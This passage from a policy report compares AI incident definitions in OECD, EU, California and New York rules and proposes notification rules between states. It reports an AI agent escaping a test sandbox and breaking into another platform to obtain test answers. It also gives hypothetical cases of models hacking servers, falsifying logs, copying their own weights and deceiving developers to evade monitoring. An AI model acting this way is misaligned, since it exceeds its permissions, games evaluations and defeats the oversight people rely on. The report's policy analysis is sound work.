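| Misuse of devices | Makes, sells, obtains or possesses hacking tools or passwords without right | Must intend their use in one of the other three offences or in illegal interception of data | No minimum |

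An intruder who enters a hospital network and only looks around has committed illegal access. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage, which a scale and effects test would require. The drafters exempted hacking tools used for authorised security testing but included no matching exemption in the illegal access offence. A researcher who enters a system uninvited to expose a flaw may therefore be committing a crime, depending on how each country interprets "without right".

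The word "serious" appears without a definition, and Article 21 leaves the exact description of each offence to national law. Countries can therefore agree to the same offence but enforce different versions of it. The Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Azerbaijan will punish interference with data only if it causes serious harm, and illegal access only if the intruder breaches security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. Qatar does not accept the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images.

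As of 4 December 2026, the convention had 96 signatures and three ratifications, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, and all three have refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about it. The United States has not signed. After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it "continues to review the treaty".

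Much of the criticism concerns police powers. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, explain that many governments mainly wanted a wide scope for collecting electronic evidence, and got it. States can share this evidence for any "serious crime", which the convention defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The threshold is exact, but each government sets its own sentences. If one state punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, it can ask another for a critic's emails. The second state may refuse a request that amounts to political persecution, and the convention requires its parties to respect human rights, but a government that shares the first state's views may agree to the request.

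Before the convention's adoption, the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments, warned that states could misuse it for repression at home and abroad. CEPA's *UN Threatens Internet Freedom, Privacy, and Due Process* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce called the convention "fundamentally flawed". Non-governmental organisations may also have little say in how governments apply it, because in January 2026 states failed to agree on rules for their participation in the convention's meetings. The chair of the talks said that cybercriminals were "cheering", according to the GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime.

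Governments are already discussing additional offences. Russia originally asked for a treaty covering extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities" (Meduza, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*), and is now seeking some of this again in a supplementary protocol. Its draft includes extremism, the criminal use of AI, and any other intentional unlawful act committed through computer systems that causes "substantial harm" (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). China would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI.

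Russia's last category would undo what made the convention acceptable, because it replaces a description of conduct with an undefined level of harm and would let each government decide what is unlawful. The United Kingdom wants proof of a gap before states add anything, and Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the underlying act. Brazil supports a protocol but warned against offences that lack enough international agreement, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. The United States considers the talks premature. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the existing offences are technology-neutral, so a person who uses AI to break into a network already commits illegal access.

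The convention offers little help against governments. If Arvia's soldiers delete Belmora's hospital records, Belmora can charge them with interference with data. It will probably never get them into a courtroom, because Arvia has no reason to hand over people who followed its orders. The convention also doesn't make Arvia itself responsible for the deletion.

### What the drafters left alone

None of the five texts specifies how many people an act must kill or how much money it must cost to be prohibited. Each also lets powerful governments continue something they valued.

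| Text | How the drafters avoided a harm threshold | Who decides doubtful cases | What governments could still do under the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of Aggression | Listed acts | The Security Council | Arm and fund foreign rebels without "sending" them |
| Test-ban treaty | Banned every explosion | Each government, until the treaty takes effect | Experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction |
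| Chemical Weapons Convention | Defined weapons by purpose | The members, with the help of inspectors | Use tear gas for policing |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Named manoeuvres | The two navies | Follow and watch each other's ships |
| Cybercrime convention | Described offences by private persons | National courts | Order their own agents to hack foreign systems |

Other rules may forbid some of the activities in the last column. For example, the ban on the use of force forbids arming rebels. But if drafters had insisted on covering these activities, they would probably have lost the support of the governments whose agreement mattered most.

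Who judges a violation affects how much a vague word matters. Naval officers who meet regularly can work out what a safe distance is, but the Security Council cannot settle what "gravity" means when a permanent member is the accused. National courts can apply "serious harm" to a hacker, but rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's courts to apply it to their own soldiers.

### Terrorism: where the same methods failed

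India proposed a comprehensive convention on international terrorism in 1996, but the UN has still not adopted one. The draft uses several methods that worked elsewhere. It covers individual offenders, requires intent, and names effects such as death, serious injury and serious damage to property. It also says the act's purpose must be to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to act.

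Governments came close to agreement on this description. A UN Sixth Committee working group report, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2010), includes a prepared text of Articles 1, 2 and 4 to 27 of a draft convention. The missing Article 3 would set out whom the convention does not cover. One proposal exempts the activities of "armed forces" during armed conflict. Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim states, wanted to exempt "the parties" to a conflict, including under foreign occupation. Exempting "the parties" could protect a Palestinian armed group that attacks Israeli soldiers, while exempting "armed forces" would more clearly protect a state's army. Delegates also disagreed about how far the convention should exempt what armed forces do in peacetime.

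Governments do not agree on which fighters have a legitimate cause, and many want to be sure that the definition never covers their own forces or allies. A better list of violent acts or a more exact number of deaths would not resolve this disagreement. The purpose test helped with chemicals because governments broadly agreed that treating water is legitimate and gassing soldiers is not.

Support for the general idea of a terrorism convention has done little to get the draft finished. In July 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a resolution urging members to "make every effort" to adopt the convention, according to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*. India's representative used the occasion to condemn double standards. The Assembly has also recommended another working group to finish the draft, according to the United Nations' *Sixth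 Committee (Legal)*.

States have had more success defining particular kinds of violence than defining terrorism as a whole. They agreed on treaties against hijacking aircraft in 1970, taking hostages in 1979 and bombing public places in 1997. Each treaty describes what the offender does and requires governments to prosecute or extradite suspects. A hijacker can therefore face trial even in countries that disagree about whether he is a terrorist.

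## What do existing definitions of an AI incident cover?

Governments have not agreed on a prohibited act for AI, but several have defined events that companies must or may report. The main definitions come from the European Union, the US states of California and New York, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. A report need not accuse anyone of breaking the law, so the drafters could avoid many of the questions that stalled the cyber talks. They still had to decide how serious an event must be to count, and whether to include events in which nobody was hurt.

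### The OECD's definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a comparison of more than 30 existing frameworks. An AI incident, as they define it, can be a single event, a series of events or a circumstance. Developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in it, must have caused at least one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly:

- injury or harm to people's health;
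- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Each item is broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Misuse counts whether or not the user meant harm, so a thief who clones a voice and a clinic whose software misreads a scan can both cause an AI incident.

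An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also defines serious hazards, serious incidents and disasters. Suppose an AI system sets the doses for drug pumps in Belmora's hospitals. If it orders too much of a drug and a nurse notices in time, the event is a hazard, or a serious hazard if the dose could have killed the patient. If the overdose makes the patient sick for a day, it is an incident, and if the patient dies, it is a serious incident. If the same error poisons patients across Belmora until the country can no longer cope, it is a disaster.

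None of these definitions includes a number. Perset and Aranda write that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. They also allow several small incidents to count as a serious one, but do not specify how many it takes. Governments that adopt the OECD's terms can still disagree about how severe an incident is, as they do about the scale and effects of a cyber operation.

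In December 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, approved a common format for reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible criteria and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it;
- who is submitting the report;
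- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The optional criteria include the date, the country where the incident occurred, the organisation that built or deployed the system, whether anyone used it wrongfully, and how autonomous it was. Leaving these optional makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers who used AI-generated images to pose as Brad Pitt. She could hardly be expected to know which company's software they used. But a government that received only the mandatory information might not learn where an event happened or whom to call. Perset and colleagues let national authorities make more of the criteria mandatory.

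The OECD framework does not require anyone to report incidents. Its AI Incidents Monitor has mostly collected events from news coverage, so it misses intrusions that companies do not disclose.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way as the OECD, which modelled its definition partly on the EU's draft. The term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

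The qualifying words have odd results. Only the item on fundamental rights has no seriousness requirement, so a system that unlawfully rejects one job applicant because of her sex could cause a serious incident. A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. Read literally, this requirement excludes a power cut that affects millions of people if engineers restore the supply after two days and nobody suffers serious harm.

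Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must not, without first telling the authorities, alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

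The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a malfunction may include a wrong classification, a sharp drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the permanence of the damage helps determine whether harm to property is serious.

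Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet because a European Union amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety law. Under the same amendment, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

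The Act's other reporting duty has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The rule, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

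A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets more exact deadlines for the providers of these models. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, even if it injures no one. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to another computer.

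### California and New York

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
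- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

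According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of these categories to events that result in harm. But they kept another way for the state to learn about danger in advance. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. These summaries will not necessarily describe a particular escape or intrusion.

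New York also narrowed its bill. The version that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill as a whole imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

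New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says the report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules.

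Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically.

### The definitions compared

The EU column on general-purpose models combines the Act with the voluntary code.

| | OECD | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
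| Who must report? | Nobody, but anyone may | The system's provider | The model's provider | The developer of a frontier model |
| Actual or possible harm? | Actual for an incident, possible for a hazard | Actual | Actual, but the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Actual in three categories, increased risk in the fourth |
| Numerical limits on harm? | None | None | None | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for catastrophic risk; none for the categories based on bodily injury |
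| Deadline | None | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | California: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; New York: 72 hours |
| Does loss of control without injury count? | As a hazard, if it could plausibly lead to harm | Only if it causes another listed harm | Only if it causes another listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if the model deceives its developer and demonstrates much greater catastrophic risk, or if it causes catastrophic damage |
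| Does intent matter? | No | No | No | Not a person's intent, but "deceptive techniques" may raise the question of a model's |
| In effect? | Published in 2024, not binding | From December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | Since August 2025 | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 |

### One event, different answers

Suppose an Arvian company asks its newest model for a report on fish stocks. The model finds a password in a public document, logs in to a restricted server at Belmora's fisheries ministry and copies 400 files about planned catch limits. Nobody told it to do this. The company notices the next day and deletes the copies before anyone has used them. The server keeps running, and the files contain no personal data.

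This is probably a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because a model that breaks into one server could plausibly break into another and damage it. A Belmoran official might call it an incident, arguing that the ministry's bill for checking its network is a financial loss and therefore harm to property. The EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply, because a general research assistant is not normally high-risk.

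It is less clear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models would require a report. The event caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The company might have to report the event as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, but could argue that copying 400 files was not serious, or that the code covers breaches of a model's own security and not break-ins by the model. California and New York would probably not require a report, because nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer.

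Small changes to the facts alter these answers.

| What happens | OECD | EU: general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies the files | Hazard, perhaps an incident | Perhaps reportable under the code | Probably not reportable |
| The files include inspectors' medical records | Incident, if the copying violates their privacy | Probably reportable, if EU law protects the inspectors | Probably not reportable |
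| The model also falsifies its activity log to deceive the company | Hazard, perhaps an incident | Perhaps reportable under the code | Reportable if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| The copying overloads the server, a patrol boat loses its navigation data and a sailor breaks a leg | Incident | Reportable if the injury counts as serious harm to health | Reportable if the company had lost control of the model |

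In the first two rows, the model does the same thing, and only the contents of the files differ. In the last row, a report in California may depend on whether a boat was using the server. Belmora's government would want to know about all four events, mainly because a foreign company's model had entered its network.

A real case from July 2026 led to similar disagreements. During an internal test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the three American state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and because the event caused little financial damage and no injuries, it is hard to prove that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

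European law may lead to a different result. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act required a report but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office and published an account of the event.

### Near misses and floods of reports

A definition that requires actual harm excludes most of the events a regulator could learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar ratio, but the same fault can lead to harm or to a near miss, as in the drug pump example, where the system makes the same mistake whether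 or not a nurse notices it.

Waiting for harm also makes a report less useful. Even without a reporting law, a government will usually hear about an event that kills 50 people. The fourth category in the American laws can apply before anyone is hurt, but the developer must first establish that the model was deceptive and that the event demonstrates much greater risk. Arnold and Llerena object that investigators often need the details of an event to answer those questions, and that the purpose of a report is to provide them.

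A definition that includes every possible harm could bring in more reports than officials can review carefully. Suppose Belmora receives 20 reports of harmful AI incidents a year and extends the reporting duty to near misses. At the highest ratio of near misses to harmful incidents in the hospital research, it would receive another 6,000 reports a year. Without more staff, officials could easily overlook a report that a model had entered a power company's network.

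The OECD's definition of a hazard is broader still, because it includes circumstances as well as events. Wei and Heim distinguish a flaw in a system, a situation in which the flaw could cause harm, a near miss and a harmful event. The OECD's "hazard" can cover the first three. If a model sometimes invents drug doses, that flaw may be a hazard before anyone has asked the model about a drug. A duty to report only near misses would therefore be much narrower than a duty to report every hazard. It would also be easier to apply, because a near miss is an event and a company can record when it occurred.

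Vague wording also makes evasion easier. Wei and Heim recount how American carmakers exploited unclear rules on which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. Some denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. Precise wording can leave loopholes too. Some American states exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

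Wei and Heim suggest combining mandatory reporting of severe harm with voluntary reporting of near misses and flaws. Their main model is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes the names of people who file reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines do.

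The two kinds of system work better when they are separate, because people report fewer of their own mistakes when they expect punishment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the EU's system both purposes, early warning and holding providers accountable. Wei and Heim find that such systems are rare.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as cyber operations and biology, and failures of safety measures, even when nobody is harmed. Companies could remove identifying details and combine less urgent events in periodic reports, which would make the larger number of events easier to handle. But "unexpected" is vague, and a company that had often seen its model break into other systems could claim that it expected another break-in. A duty based on what the model does would be harder to evade.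 The UN cybercrime convention treats unauthorised entry as an offence without requiring damage, and a reporting rule could similarly apply whenever a model enters a system without permission.

### What states could borrow

The OECD's list of harms is the most useful starting point for an agreement between states, because the EU already uses similar categories and officials from countries including the United States, Japan and India contributed to the reporting framework. Governments could also distinguish incidents from hazards, accept an incomplete first report as the EU does, and adopt the Commission's assurance that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Officials could then give a warning before anyone has established who was to blame.

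China and Russia belong to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI, and they might want a different list. Wei and Heim note that a 2023 Chinese regulation requires generative AI companies to report "illegal content" to the government. If an international definition included harmful content, governments would again have to settle whether information can be an attack. The OECD's definition has this problem too, since it counts disinformation as a possible violation of rights. An agreement limited to events such as injuries, disrupted services and unauthorised entry would avoid most of that dispute.

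None of these definitions identifies a responsible state. The laws place duties on companies, and the OECD's form does not even require the name of the company that built the system. If the fisheries files were on a server in Belmora, the model ran in a third country and the company had its headquarters in Arvia, the form would not show which government must investigate. Identifying that government would matter even if no government had ordered the intrusion, because a state might still have a duty of due diligence.

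The laws also have no general procedure for incidents that cross borders. Article 73 directs reports to the EU member state where the incident occurred, so it does not require a report to Belmora if Belmora is outside the EU. The text of California's law published by Counsel Stack permits officials to pass reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU can share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. This does not guarantee that the victim will be warned.

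*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where these affected the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

Hostile intent is also missing from the OECD form. A mandatory question on how the AI system relates to the incident groups "overreliance and intentional misuse" in a single answer, which could describe either a nurse who trusted a faulty dose or a spy who used a model to steal files. An optional question about wrongful use allows more detail but does not distinguish a criminal from a foreign intelligence service. The omission is reasonable in a first report, since the victim may not yet know who was responsible, but it would be a serious gap in a prohibition, which might need to treat an attack differently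 from an accident.

The lists of harm also omit injury to a state's authority over its own systems. Many governments would call it a breach of sovereignty if another state copied their files without damaging anything, but such copying does not fit easily into any of the four harms. Adding "unauthorised entry into a government system" to the list, rather than "breach of sovereignty", would avoid the dispute over whether sovereignty is a rule at all.

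Finally, the laws exclude some of the acts that rival governments fear most. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US federal government. If Arvia had similar exemptions and its intelligence service deliberately used a model to copy Belmora's files, the company that built the model might have to report less than if the model had copied them by accident.

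## Which AI incidents should one government report to another?

Under the laws on AI incidents, companies report to regulators. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a way to alert each other, but they did not define which incidents it would cover.

### The American–Chinese channel

After Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The seventh item in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) is an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has almost the same sentence but refers to "SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation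 On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, "super intelligence" (SI). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference doesn't matter as long as American officials treat the two terms as synonyms. But many people use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, and an official who read the term that way could argue that no SI incident has ever happened.

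Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The Chinese text schedules the next exchange "in November 2026" and the American text "by November 2026". China's commerce ministry told reporters that the first exchange took place during trade talks shortly before the summit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for the channel in those talks. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Neither government explained which channel an official should use if an AI model entered a military network.

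Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel in a speech on 10 November. As Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases it, either nation could use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. This makes a model's home country responsible for giving the warning, which is sensible because the victim may not know about the incident. The description leaves unclear which models count as a country's own. If a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download and a gang in a third country uses it to attack an American bank, China may know less about the attack than the bank does.

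A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified for an alert, or what either side should do after one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

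Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

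None of these accounts mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue. The presidents' conversation may have been the promised November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Neither government has published a threshold. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Older agreements that require notice without blame

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents, because if a warhead exploded by mistake, the other side might take it for the start of a war. In September 1971 they signed an agreement that obliges each to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The words "possible" and "unexplained" mean that a government must notify the other without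 waiting to be certain that a weapon will explode or to learn the cause.

The 1971 agreement also applies to the side that is alarmed. A government must notify the other if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with that system, when this could create a risk of war. It can do so without accusing anyone. Each side must also give advance notice of any missile it will launch beyond its own territory in the other's direction, even though nothing has gone wrong.

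At first the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on the hotline they had set up in 1963 for urgent messages. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The centres began by exchanging the missile launch notices that earlier agreements required, and later arms control treaties added others, such as notices of inspections. Most of these messages are routine, but operators who handle them every week are more likely to know what to do with an alarming one.

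Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees another benefit in the centres' short, formatted messages. To agree on a form for AI incidents, two governments must first consider what information they need and which office will supply it.

The centres have carried more than arms control notices. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for questions about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. That message was an accusation, so even a channel meant for neutral notices can be used for complaints. Some states worried that the UN's contact directory could be used the same way.

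Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which covers civilian accidents, in September 1986. The reactor at Chernobyl had exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The convention requires notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", but it does not specify a level of radiation.

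Under the 1986 convention, a government must tell the countries that may be affected by a nuclear accident what happened, when and where. It can contact them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty covers accidents at facilities run by "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", which includes privately owned reactors. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but governments may report those voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would.

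The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, contain the most detailed procedure. When health officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they answer four questions from Annex 2:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
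- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and new subtypes of human influenza, require notice in every case. Nobody has to establish who caused the outbreak. The WHO's director-general decides separately whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting a committee of experts.

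"Serious" and "unusual" are as vague as the terms that divided states in the cyber talks, but no single question decides whether a government must report. A government that denies an outbreak is serious must still report it if it is unexpected and likely to spread. The WHO can also act on information from other sources and ask a government to confirm it. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authorities about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO asked China for information the next day, and China replied on 3 January.

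### Four questions for AI: an illustration

Suppose Arvia and Belmora adapt the four questions to AI. The versions below are illustrative and are not taken from any government's proposal. Each government must notify the other within 24 hours if it answers yes to at least two of the questions about an event involving a model built or run in its country.

In the first invented event, a customer asks an Arvian company's AI agent to compare shipping prices. The agent guesses a password, enters a Belmoran port's server and reads the schedule of arriving ships. It changes nothing, but Belmora's navy also uses the port.

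In the second case, an AI system sends ambulances in Arvia's capital to the wrong addresses for six hours, and three patients die. An Arvian company built the system for that city alone.

| Health question | AI version | The port | The ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Has the event caused serious harm, or could it easily have done so? | No, the agent only read a schedule | Yes, three people died |
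| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Did the system go beyond its instructions or get around a safeguard? | Yes, nobody told it to guess a password | No, it did its assigned task badly |
| Could it spread internationally? | Did the event reach another country, or could the same fault cause harm there? | Yes, the server is in Belmora | No, nobody else uses the system |
| Could other countries restrict travel or trade? | Could another government mistake the event for a hostile act? | Yes, because of the navy | No |
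| Result | | Three yes answers: Arvia must notify Belmora | One yes answer: no duty to notify |

Arvia has to report the harmless look at a schedule but not the three deaths, because the notice is meant to help Belmora, which can do nothing about ambulances in another country. Arvia's own regulator should investigate the deaths. If a Belmoran city had bought the same dispatch system, the answer to the third question would be yes and Arvia would have to give notice. Belmora could then switch the system off before anyone died there.

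The second question leaves out the word "unexpected" because that word would give companies the same excuse as in reports to regulators. The fourth question replaces restrictions on travel and trade with the danger LaRoche describes, that a technical event looks like an attack. Both versions of the fourth question concern how other governments are likely to react.

One weakness of this test is that it could produce too many notices. The answer to the second and third questions is yes whenever an agent breaks into a foreign computer without orders, so Arvia would have to report every such break-in, however trivial. That avoids arguments about what "serious" means, but Arvia and Belmora may want fewer urgent notices. They could require immediate notice only if the answer to the first or fourth question is also yes, and collect the other cases in a weekly message. The port incident would still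 require immediate notice, because Belmora might suspect Arvia's navy.

Espionage is a harder problem. If Arvia's intelligence service had ordered the agent to enter the port's server, the answers to the third and fourth questions would still be yes, and Arvia would have to report its own spying. No government is likely to sign such a rule. Arvia and Belmora would probably exempt operations that a government had ordered, just as the other agreements left out activities that powerful states valued. If Belmora then found an Arvian agent on the server and had received no notice, it would have to work out whether the company had failed to notice the intrusion or Arvia's spies had ordered it.

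The two governments could also keep a short list of incidents that always require notice, as the WHO does for diseases. It could plausibly include a model running on computers where its developer cannot shut it down, and a model entering a network connected to the command of nuclear weapons. Al-Sayed points out that some countries' conventional and nuclear command systems are entangled, so an intruder in one could alarm the people who run the other. She adds that the 2022 American nuclear strategy suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some strategically important non-nuclear attacks. An official who learns of such an incident should not have to spend an hour answering questions before calling the other government.

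### Would anyone answer?

A channel is useless if the other side does not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary. When relations are at their worst, a government may regard answering as a concession.

Written notices avoid part of this problem, since the recipient can read one without agreeing to talk. Regular tests, like the UN's twice-yearly checks of its contact directory, would also show whether the line works. But after a notice is delivered, it must still reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. Economic officials have led the American–Chinese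 talks on AI so far. If they also staff the channel, they will need a quick way to reach the people who defend networks and watch for missiles.

### Companies know more than their governments

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle information about weapons that governments own, but most advanced AI models belong to companies. Al-Sayed notes that the American government has only encouraged companies to share their models, and that some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. She concludes that copying the nuclear centers would be pointless without regulation of AI companies. She also fears that a channel between governments would distract from failures that developers are responsible for.

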